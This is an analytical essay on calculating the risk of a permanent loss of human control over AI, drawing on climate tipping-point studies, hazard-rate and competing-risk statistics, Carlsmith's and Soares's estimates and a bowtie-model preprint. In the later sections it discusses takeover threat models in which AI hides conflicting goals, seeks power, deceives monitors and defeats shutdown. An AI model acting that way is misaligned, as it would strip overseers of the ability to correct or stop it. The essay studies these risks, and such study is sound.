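The best-studied case of linked thresholds comes from climate science. A climate tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change leads to a large and lasting change in part of the climate system. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about five such changes:

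- a collapse of the ocean circulation that carries warm water north in the Atlantic;
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet;
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet;
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest; and
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

The question was whether each change would be triggered, meaning that the transition would start or its start would become inevitable. Triggering a change is close to crossing a point of no return, since an ice sheet may take many centuries to melt after its melting becomes inevitable.

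Fifty-two experts filled in a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006, and 43 gave probabilities. They considered three ranges of warming up to 2200. For each change they chose to assess, they gave a lower and an upper probability. The lower one corresponds to the most the expert would pay for a bet worth one dollar if the event happens, and the upper one to the least they would accept to sell it. An expert with no idea could answer 0 to 100%. A third of all the intervals were at least 50 percentage points wide.

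Kriegler and colleagues then combined the answers of the experts who had rated their own knowledge of each subject most highly. Because the researchers could not reliably tell whose judgement was best, they calculated one result by giving every expert equal weight and another by varying the weights widely to find the lowest defensible figure. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes.

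| Warming since 2000 | Lower bound with equal weights | Lower bound with the most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were close to 100%, except for 86% under low warming with equal weights. The study therefore gives reasons to reject a very low total for medium or high warming, but it does not give a best estimate.

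All five changes share warming as a cause, and the table gives each range of warming its own row, much as the earlier calculation separated hard and easy alignment. To get one figure for the future, an analyst would need a probability for each range. If these were 20%, 60% and 20%, for example, the lower bounds calculated with equal weights would average 37%.

The experts also had to imagine learning that one change had already been triggered, and then say whether and by what factor they would revise the probability of another. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of changes, and in seven of those they expected the first change to make the second more likely. Melting in Greenland, for example, would raise sea levels, which could destabilise the ice in West Antarctica. Kriegler and colleagues noted that later research had cast doubt on this mechanism.

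Such a link can make several changes more likely to occur together without making it more likely that at least one occurs. The expert's overall probability for the second change should already include cases in which the first comes before it. If those overall probabilities stay fixed, a stronger positive link tends to lower the chance of at least one change, because the changes overlap more often.

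The participants were volunteers, so people who worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Being asked about a particular disaster can also make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues reduced this second bias by letting experts set the lower end of their probability range at zero. The experts did so in 71% of cases for low warming, but in only 10% for high warming. The answers date from 2005 and 2006, when scientists knew much less about the ice sheets.

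### Newer estimates and the effect of carbon releases

Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025), in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, used a computer model instead of a questionnaire. They simulated five emission scenarios up to 2500, with 5,000 runs each. For every run, they drew different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and a threshold temperature for each of 16 parts of the climate system. A part counted as triggered in a run if warming exceeded its threshold.

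In the scenario closest to current policies, with a median warming of 2.8 °C by 2100, the average probability of being triggered across the 16 parts was 62% to 64%. The lower figure counts only cases in which the long-run temperature, after any temporary peak, stays above the threshold. An average of 62% means that about ten of the 16 parts would be triggered on average, however the parts are linked. The chance of triggering at least one is higher, at more than 90%, because five parts each had a probability above 90% and the chance of at least one cannot be lower than the chance of any single part.

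Four of the parts also appear in the older study. A 2016 paper by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek estimated average probabilities from the experts' intervals. Deutloff and colleagues compared those averages with their own estimates for a similar amount of warming, which were lower.

| Part of the climate system | Average from the experts' intervals | Deutloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 39% |
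| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

With the older averages, the chance of triggering at least one of the four could be from 52% to 100%, and would be 87% if the four were independent. With the newer averages, it must be at least 96%, so the links between the four hardly affect it. The links would still affect how many of the four are triggered together.

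The two columns are not strictly comparable, since the experts were looking ahead to 2200 and the model does not estimate probabilities for a particular year. Deutloff and colleagues think newer evidence, including observations of ice loss in Greenland and West Antarctica, explains most of the difference. But their figure for West Antarctica may be too high, because the curve they fitted to its possible thresholds reaches its 95th percentile at 2.3 °C, while the assessment they relied on put that percentile at 3 °C. Without West Antarctica, the lower limit would still be 93%, the figure for Greenland.

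The model also includes one form of triggering. If the Amazon dies back or frozen ground in the Arctic thaws abruptly, the carbon released warms the climate and could push other parts of the climate system past their thresholds. In the scenario closest to current policies, the median extra warming peaked at about 0.2 °C, although 5% of runs had more than 0.9 °C by 2500. The carbon releases raised the average probability of triggering a part of the system from 64% to 67%. They did not set off a cascade, in which one change leads to another and then to many more.

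This was the largest increase in any of the five scenarios. With very high emissions, extra carbon makes little difference because human emissions alone push most of the 16 parts past their thresholds. With very low emissions, large carbon releases are rare.

Deutloff and colleagues left out the other physical links, such as those between the ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation. They cite 2021 work by Wunderling and others suggesting that interactions tend to make the parts less stable, and they acknowledge that cascades might still occur. The increase of three percentage points therefore measures only the effect of carbon releases.

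## How risk accumulates over time

The calculations so far gave each pathway one probability for a whole period. They did not show when a pathway would cross the threshold or how the probability over 30 years relates to the probability over a century. Both depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a pathway crosses the threshold, given that none has done so yet.

### Hazard rates

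At a constant rate of 3% a year, about 3 of every 100 worlds still under human control cross the point of no return in the next year. The number that cross falls from year to year because fewer worlds are left, although the danger to each remaining world is the same. Adding up the rate over time gives the accumulated rate, H. After 30 years at 3%, H is 0.9. The chance that a crossing has happened by then is

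total probability = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −H. For H = 0.9 the total is 59.3%. H is not a probability and can exceed 1.

When there are several pathways, the total rate of crossing a point of no return is the sum of their rates. Adding ordinary probabilities double-counts cases in which more than one pathway crosses, but in a very short interval such cases are so unlikely that the overlap is negligible. The rates add even if the pathways are linked, provided that each rate is conditional on no pathway having crossed so far. If an analyst has studied each pathway in isolation, the separate rates can be added unchanged only if the pathways are independent.

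The rate at which risk accumulates is seldom constant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress and distinguishes two sources of hazard. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, while step risk builds up with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. A slower path therefore carries the same step risk and more state risk, unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer.

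*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same split. Its baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which means an H of 1.39, and puts three quarters of that H in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes the last three months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe is then 29% in the first half, and a world that survives the first half would then face a 65% chance in the second. The 75% is an input to the model, not evidence of how large the risk is. The hazard also includes catastrophic failures and losses of control that people might recover from.

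### The first crossing

Suppose three independent pathways each have a constant rate of 2.31% a year. Each has an even chance of crossing its point of no return within 30 years, so three forecasters who studied one pathway each would all report a median of 30 years. The combined rate is 6.93% a year, and the chance that at least one pathway has crossed reaches 50% after 10 years. There is a 25% chance that the first crossing comes within 4.2 years.

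Over those 10 years, each pathway alone has only a 20.6% chance of crossing its point of no return. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794, or 50%. After 30 years, that chance falls to 12.5%.

The median time to the first crossing is exactly a third of each pathway's median only if the three pathways are independent and their rates are constant. If each rate started at zero and rose in proportion to time, with each pathway's median still 30 years, the median time to the first crossing would be 17.3 years. If one shared cause triggered all three crossings at once, the median would stay at 30 years.

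### Competing risks

People can permanently lose control only once, so once one pathway causes that loss, the others no longer can. Statisticians call these competing risks, like cancer and heart disease in a patient who may die of either.

If two independent pathways have constant rates of 2% and 1% a year, the total risk of crossing a point of no return over 30 years is 59.3%. At every moment the first pathway is twice as likely to cross as the second, so it accounts for two thirds of the crossings.

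| Over 30 years | Both pathways open | First pathway blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The first pathway causes the crossing | 39.6% | 0% |
| The second pathway causes the crossing | 19.8% | 25.9% |
| Total | 59.3% | 25.9% |

Blocking the first pathway keeps 396 of 1,000 worlds from crossing through it, but 61 of those later cross through the second because they are exposed to it for longer. The total risk therefore falls by 33.4 percentage points rather than 39.6. Over 100 years, many more of the saved worlds cross through the second pathway, and blocking the first lowers the total only from 95.0% to 63.2%.

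A pathway's share of the crossings also depends on the rates of the other pathways. If the second pathway's rate rose from 1% to 4% a year, the first would cause the crossing in 27.8% of worlds instead of 39.6%, even though its own rate had not changed. Someone who only counted crossings might wrongly conclude that the first pathway had become safer.

### What records of first crossings cannot show

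*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that records of which cause came first, and when, cannot show whether the causes are independent. Tsiatis imagined an animal exposed to several causes of death and gave each cause a "potential survival time", the age at which the animal would die if no other cause existed. The records contain only the earliest of these times. For any such records, there is a set of independent causes that would have produced the same ones.

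A model with independent causes can therefore fit the data perfectly even when the causes are linked. Tsiatis remarked that researchers often ended their studies by expressing satisfaction with such a fit. In one of his examples, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 37% chance of reaching age 10 (in arbitrary units). An analyst who had perfect records but assumed the causes were independent would calculate 14%.

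Suppose we had complete records of 1,000 worlds, of which 396 crossed a point of no return through the first pathway above and 198 through the second. At least three accounts would fit those records, and they imply different effects from blocking the first pathway.

| What the second pathway would have done in the 396 worlds | Total after blocking the first |
|---|---|
| It would not have crossed in any of them by year 30 | 19.8% |
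| It would have crossed at its usual rate of 1% a year | 25.9% |
| It would have crossed moments later in all of them | 59.3% |

In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson describe the same problem for a machine that can fail in two ways. They credit the statistician Peterson with the limits on what can be inferred from such records, which in this case are 19.8% and 59.3%.

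Extra information can narrow the range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on other characteristics of each case remove the ambiguity, for two common families of models. Knowledge of how the causes work also helps. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* points out that a death from heart disease would be informative about a person's risk of cancer if the two diseases shared risk factors. For AI, no permanent loss of control has occurred, so nobody has even the incomplete kind of record that Tsiatis considered. Any claim that the pathways are independent or linked therefore has to rest on how they work.

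### The state of vulnerability

At a constant rate, however low, a crossing becomes almost certain over a long enough period. Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI without using hazard rates. They argue that society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system either has the capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, or could acquire them by itself. People may bring this about by giving capable systems more access for economic or military advantage, or an AI system may do so by getting around its restrictions.

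The trigger, or catalyst, is a malfunction. It may be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault in a system whose goals are as intended. For example, when a user asked an early language model about one rare string of characters, it explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not eliminate faults of this kind.

From there the argument runs as follows.

- To stay safe for good in a state of vulnerability, society would need every such system to work without a catalyst for its whole service life.
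- People usually discover malfunctions only after they happen, so nobody could prove in advance that none will occur.
- Society should therefore assume that a loss of control will come, either at once or later. In the second case Stix and colleagues call it "suspended".
- Every change in a system's capabilities or in how people use it reopens the question, so each deployment is another roll of the dice.

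Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the suspended condition "inherently unstable". It recommends that society avoid or delay the state of vulnerability and, if that fails, use several layers of safeguards to keep any loss of control suspended.

The third step is a rule for planning. If nobody can prove a system safe, that is a good reason to prepare for failure, but it does not make failure highly likely. If there were a 10% chance that the systems were safe, the total probability of failure could never exceed 90%, however long people waited.

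The argument's prediction also includes losses of control that people could contain at great sacrifice, so the predicted event is not necessarily a point of no return. Suppose losses of control occurred at a rate of 4% a year and people had a 95% chance of recovering from each, whatever had happened before. Within 100 years, there would be a 98.2% chance of at least one loss of control but an 18.1% chance of a permanent one.

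The risk also need not stay the same from one deployment to the next. If every deployment had a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the total risk would be 63% after 100 deployments and 99% after 500. If the chance halved each time, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the total would never reach 2%. Society can therefore have a lasting chance of escape even if the chance of a catalyst never falls to zero.

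### When the accumulated rate stays finite

The total probability tends to 100% only if the accumulated rate grows without limit. A falling rate prevents this only if it falls fast enough to keep the accumulated rate finite. In each of these invented cases, the rate starts at 3% a year.

| The rate after the start | Total by year 100 | Total by year 1,000 | Total for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 95.0% | almost 100% | 100% |
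| Falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on | 51.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Halves every 10 years | 35.1% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Halves every 10 years until it reaches 0.1%, then stays there | 37.5% | 74.6% | 100% |

In the second case, the rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual crossing. In the fourth, it falls quickly at first, but the small rate that remains is enough to make a crossing certain. Only the third case leaves people a chance of never crossing, and that chance is 64.9%.

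*What is existential security*, a forum post about Ord's book *The Precipice*, quotes a similar calculation for existential catastrophe. At a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving every century would be about 90.5%. Ord compares this to keeping within a fixed risk budget for the whole future. According to the post, the risk need not keep falling forever if the future is finite. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

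Keeping a loss of control suspended therefore requires safeguards that keep improving, or a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows how redundancy could provide this improvement, using data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of surviving a year. Suppose the owner has one drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, replacing any that fail. The chance of losing all the drives is 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. The data then has a 29% chance of surviving forever, the same as a single drive's chance of surviving 1.79 years.

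The drives must fail independently. If a fire had a 2% chance each year of destroying every drive, the yearly risk could not fall below 2%, and the data would eventually be lost. A common cause of failure sets a minimum yearly risk for AI safeguards in the same way.

The rate could also rise. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI that transforms the economy makes consumption grow exponentially, and the extinction hazard rises by the same amount every year. In another, the hazard levels off at a ceiling. In both, the accumulated rate grows without limit. Stix and colleagues' conclusion requires a rate that behaves like this, or at least one that falls too slowly to keep the total finite. They give reasons to expect growing pressure to deploy AI, but they do not rule out safeguards improving faster.

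### The time of perils

An older debate about existential risk as a whole concerns whether such a rate will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the stage at which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit its own powers. Ord and others think humanity is in such a period now and could reach lasting safety if it survives.

People who think existential risk is very high usually conclude that reducing it is enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this in *High risk, low reward* (2023), arguing that if the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long whatever people do this century. At a constant risk of 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life.

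A time of perils changes the result only if it is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad calculated the value, in centuries of human life, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth. The figures below assume a risk of 20% a century during the perils and 0.1% a century afterwards.

| Length of the perils | Chance of getting through | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16.0 |
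| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 |

With two centuries of peril and a later risk of 1% a century, the value falls from 16.0 to 1.6.

Thorstad then examined three reasons to expect such a drop in risk. The first is that humanity will become wiser, such as by growing more patient or united, but he found this short on detail. If humanity united, for example, a government that had acted for 5% of the world's people would act for all of them, a twentyfold increase, but he thought the change required was far larger. The second is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids but do little against AI or engineered diseases, which account for most of the estimated risk.

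Thorstad took an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that the model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and biological risks come from technology. He also doubted that governments would spend the ideal amount on safety, because each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

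In a later version of the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made technology itself raise the hazard rate and wrote that the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They also argued that stopping technological progress would not bring lasting safety, because any fixed level of technology has some hazard, which then accumulates for ever. But they gave an example in which faster progress is fatal. Let t be the time in years and the hazard rate be

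(1 + t)ᵏ / (1 + t)²

where the top line is the growing danger from technology and the bottom line is the effect of safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. With k = 0.5, the accumulated rate never exceeds 2, and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving for ever. With k = 1.5, the rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain.

The later model addresses the objection about consumption, but its optimistic result still depends on a planner who makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the earlier model, adds that the chance of long-run survival in that model depends heavily on two assumed numbers for which there is little evidence. Even if Thorstad is right that the arguments for a falling rate are weak, the rate may still fall.

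Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. If people could not correct or replace that entity, giving it control would itself be a point of no return, even if it protected them from the other dangers.

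## What happens when the sum is attempted for AI

Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence contains no probabilities, but others have attempted the full calculation for AI. One well-known estimate multiplies six probabilities, and a recent model adds up six pathways. Both results depend heavily on how the parts are linked.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one pathway, in which people permanently lose power to AI systems whose objectives conflict with theirs. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers systems that make and carry out plans and understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. These systems also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

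Carlsmith divided the pathway into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
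| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The point of no return comes at the fifth premise, so his figures imply a 5.4% chance of crossing it by this pathway. The sixth premise is about how bad crossing it would be.

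In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest increases in several of the probabilities can produce a rise of that size. For example, raising the first five figures to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46% (illustrative numbers, not his revised ones) would double the result. Someone who became certain of the first two premises and kept the other four figures unchanged would get 9.9%.

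Carlsmith called his 2021 figure a "highly-unstable" subjective estimate and wrote that there are many other ways to worry about AI. The figure covers one pathway and leaves out others, such as gradual disempowerment by systems that do what their owners want. It also covers only the period up to 2070, and one reviewer objected that this framing counts a world as safe if it has avoided catastrophe by then, even if it is still in danger.

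### The multiple stage fallacy

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the chance was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

People at MIRI generally object to estimates of this form because products shrink quickly, so an analyst can reach a low number without giving any figure that looks unreasonable. Five stages at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give about 33%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages, credits MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky with naming this the "multiple stage fallacy".

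The multiplication is correct, since it follows the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities. The criticism is that people who use it tend to make two mistakes.

One is to estimate a later stage without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose an analyst is torn between two views of the world. On the pessimistic view, each of five stages has a 90% chance, and on the optimistic view each has a 30% chance. At even odds, the first stage has a 60% chance. Using 60% for every stage gives

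0.6⁵ = 7.8%

But each stage that comes true is evidence for the pessimistic view. After four of them, the analyst should be almost 99% sure of that view and give the fifth stage 89%. The right answer is the average of the results on the two views:

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = 29.6%

This adjustment is hard to make in practice because it means imagining having been wrong several times in a row. One writer compared the probabilities that different reviewers gave to Carlsmith's premises and found that reviewers who gave higher figures for hard alignment also tended to give higher figures for full disempowerment, perhaps because both reflect a general expectation of sudden change. The writer admitted that the statistics were too weak to show much.

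The other mistake is to treat an optional stage as a required one. Carlsmith's product is the chance that all six premises are true, so it omits any catastrophe in which one of them is false. For example, AI systems that are each safe might still cause a loss of control through their interactions. His figures give a 31.2% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. If people had a 5% chance of permanently losing control in that case, this would add 1.6 percentage points to the 5.4%.

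Both mistakes can be avoided. Carlsmith stated each probability as conditional, limited his claim to one kind of catastrophe, and included an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. He also pointed out that an analyst who refuses to split a claim into parts may overlook how many things it requires. To show that his 5% is too low, a critic has to identify which of his figures is too low or which route he should have included.

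A long list of alternatives has the opposite weakness. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 3%, and an analyst puts each at 6%. Both figures look small, but the estimated probability of at least one disaster rises from 26% to 46%. If six required stages each have a true probability of 90% and the analyst says 80%, the estimated probability of completing all six falls from 53% to 26%.

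### Soares's list of what must go right

In July 2022 Soares, writing as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes at more than 90% in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that survival is a narrow target, because many things have to go right and a failure in any of them could be enough for ruin. He was answering people who thought he saw ruin as the narrow target. The EA Forum's entry on risk models uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one.

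Soares listed sixteen requirements in three groups.

- **The state of the world.** There must be some way of using an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation has to know and accept this plan, and to have enough time to build the system and align it. Governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical alignment.** Alignment researchers have to be closely involved in developing AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, work productively, and be able either to build on one another's results or to take a long time. They also have to do much of this before there is an AGI to study.
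- **The organisation.** Its teams must care about alignment in the right ways, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice warning signs. The people who notice them may need a lot of influence. The teams also have to avoid splitting up or leaking their technology and insights.

If the sixteen requirements were independent and humanity had a 90% chance of meeting each one, it would have an 18.5% chance of meeting them all. If the chance for each were about 86%, the result would match Soares's figure of less than 10% for survival.

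MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from 2023, repeats the claim that there are many paths to disaster for each path to a good outcome. The number of paths doesn't determine their combined probability. An airliner can crash in thousands of ways, yet nearly every flight lands safely because engineers and pilots have made each one extremely unlikely. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why people won't make each path to an AI disaster extremely unlikely too.

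Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that his requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of meeting each requirement. He added that more requirements could not lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

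Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and has a 99% chance of meeting each of sixteen requirements. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all sixteen is then 8.5%, nearly all of it from the competent case. The average chance of meeting a single requirement is 54.9%, and multiplying sixteen of those averages together would give less than 1 in 10,000. With sixteen more requirements, the chance of meeting them all would fall only to 7.2%.

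The length of the list therefore matters much less than his low opinion of humanity's competence. He supports that opinion mainly with the US government's early response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. That response was a real failure, but it is only one case, and a government might respond very differently to a danger it saw as a threat to its own power.

### Conditions missing from the list

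Each failure on the list leads to ruin only under conditions of its own. If a developer leaks its technology, for example, ruin follows only if somebody uses the technology to build an AGI, that AGI is misaligned, and people are unable to stop it. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, objected that the post treated an early rogue AI's victory as almost certain without stating this as a premise. titotal also noted that a system may do things people don't want without threatening their existence.

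Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a weak defence because people's brains did not evolve for science, and most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. In Go, only about a year passed between AI's first victory over a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof. AI passed the human range quickly at this one task, but a Go program doesn't have to obtain computers, money or helpers that its opponent can take away.

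Some of the requirements may not be necessary. Soares conceded that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. Another commenter suggested that a failed attack by an AI might set off a huge effort to prevent the next one, or that AGI might be much further away than MIRI expected.

Soares mentioned one way around the list, which is for people to learn to emulate whole human brains before they build AGI. This possibility sets a minimum for the chance of survival, though he thought that minimum was low. But he also left out deliberate misuse, which would lower the chance of survival.

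### The bullseye criticism

A computational physicist developed the objection about capability into a longer argument, comparing the dispute to a game of darts. People who expect doom often imagine possible AGIs as a large board, with the safe ones in a tiny bullseye that almost any dart would miss.

The critic answered that developers do not throw darts at random. They build and test systems to hit the target, and a system that swore at every user would not last long in development. The critic added that the dartboard analogy also applies to capability, since most possible AGIs would be unable to conquer the world. As evidence, the critic pointed to the eight billion humans, each a general intelligence that could not take over the world alone.

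Ruin requires a system that misses the first bullseye and hits the second. A system that misses both might attack and fail, which would warn people. They would then tighten security and spend more on safety research, making the next attempt harder. Other commenters objected that if one AI fails to destroy the world, somebody will build a more capable one. The critic replied that the later AI would also face better defences, and that people would win if defences improved faster than attackers.

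Suppose there are three attempts, and the first has a 10% chance of success. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 16.6%. If growing capability instead doubles the chance with each attempt, it is 56.8%. The disagreement is about which of these is closer to the truth.

The critic is right to spell out a condition that Soares left unstated, but doesn't show how large either bullseye is. The skills a company would want in an AI manager, such as planning, persuasion and cybersecurity, overlap with those a takeover would require, so ordinary commercial development may steer AI toward the second bullseye without anyone intending it. The critic also acknowledged that a weak AI might recognise its poor chances and not attack. In that case, people would get fewer warnings.

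### The same worlds in two forms

Both ways of writing the calculation give the same answer if the probabilities are consistent. Suppose two developers each build a powerful system, one after the other. The first system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and the second has a 40% chance if humanity is still in control. Any misaligned system has a 50% chance of permanently defeating people. Out of 1,000 worlds:

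| First system | Second system | Worlds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and wins | – | 100 | Ruin |
| Misaligned but people stop it | Misaligned and wins | 20 | Ruin |
| Misaligned but people stop it | Aligned, or people stop it | 80 | Survival |
| Aligned | Misaligned and wins | 160 | Ruin |
| Aligned | Misaligned but people stop it | 160 | Survival |
| Aligned | Aligned | 480 | Survival |

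In Soares's form, humanity has to survive both systems. It has a 90% chance with the first and, if it gets that far, an 80% chance with the second. The chance of ruin is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

In Carlsmith's form, ruin requires that somebody deploys a misaligned system and that such a system then wins. The first condition holds in 520 worlds and both hold in 280, so the second has a conditional probability of 280/520, or 53.8%. The chance of ruin is

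52% × 53.8% = 28%

The errors each side accuses the other of making would change the result. An analyst who used 50% instead of 53.8%, ignoring the second chance an AI gets after people stop the first, would get 26%. Leaving out the second developer would give 10%, and treating every misaligned deployment as ruinous would give 52%. Carlsmith and Soares therefore disagree about the inputs and about what each has left out, and choosing one form over the other doesn't resolve that.

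### A bowtie model with six threats

A preprint posted in June 2026 attempts the calculation for several pathways at once. It uses a bowtie diagram, in which threats on the left lead to an unwanted event in the middle, which leads to consequences on the right. Here the unwanted event is the loss of human control over advanced AI that can act strategically on its own.

The researchers gave each of six threats a starting probability and two or three safeguards. They multiplied the safeguards' chances of failing together, multiplied the result by the threat's starting probability, and added up the six pathways. Their central values give these results:

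| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that its safeguards all fail | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides goals that conflict with its training | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
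| People deliberately misuse AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the pathways add up to 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers gave every input a low, a most likely and a high value, and drew a new set of inputs in each of 1,000 simulations. The median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

Adding the pathways' probabilities assumes that the pathways are mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the central values would combine to 11.8%, so adding them would overstate the total only slightly. A larger problem is that several of the threats seem to belong to the same scenario. An AI with hidden goals might seek resources, resist shutdown and keep people from changing its values during a single takeover. The preprint's notes describe the fourth threat as a subset of alignment failures. If the six pathways overlapped completely,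 the total would be 2.7%, the probability of the most likely pathway.

The model's assumption that safeguards fail independently creates an error in the other direction. Alignment techniques and controls on computing power each protect against three of the threats, and monitoring and international governance each appear twice. An AI that could deceive its monitors might also pass its safety tests. The beta-factor model from reactor safety would add a term for such joint failures. If the safeguards within each pathway failed together as often as their individual failure probabilities allow, the probabilities of the six pathways would add up to 37.7%.

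Many of the inputs are also guesses derived from other guesses. The researchers inferred an 18% chance of power-seeking from a survey in which the median chance of extinction was 5%. They cite Carlsmith for a figure of about 65% on resistance to shutdown, but he gave 65% to two other premises, the feasibility of advanced systems and large-scale power-seeking after deployment. The preprint presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, but this is weak evidence because those estimates supplied many of the inputs.

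### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval for the risk of losing control is only three percentage points wide, mainly because the simulation draws every input independently. In a typical run, some pathways come out higher than expected and others lower, and the differences partly cancel. The narrow interval is therefore weak evidence that researchers know the risk precisely.

With the published ranges, each pathway's standard deviation is about 21% of its average, but the total's is only about 9%. Splitting every threat into four smaller independent ones would roughly halve the total's relative spread again, without adding any knowledge about AI. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would make the calculation more exact, but it would still rest on the same guesses.

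Errors in these inputs are likely to bias the risk estimate in the same direction. If alignment is harder than the researchers think, several threats are more likely and several safeguards are weaker than they estimated. The table shows approximate 90% intervals calculated from the preprint's published ranges under two assumptions.

| How the inputs vary | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Each independently of the others | About 11% to 15% |
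| All high or low together | About 6% to 23% |

The truth probably lies between these cases. The model even draws a separate failure rate each time the same safeguard appears, so in one simulated world alignment techniques could fail 38% of the time against one threat and 52% against another. Using a single draw for each repeated safeguard would widen the interval by about a fifth.

The preprint's sensitivity analysis points to the same problem. When the researchers moved all six starting probabilities to the low ends of their ranges, the total fell to 8.2%, and at the high ends it was 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the 90% interval, even though the safeguards had not changed.

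### The severity score

According to the abstract, the expected severity is 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 "conditional on the top event", meaning once people have lost control. The researchers take this as a sign that measures to limit the damage would work in most cases. But their method multiplies the severity of every consequence by the probability of losing control, so the score is low largely because it includes cases in which people never lose control.

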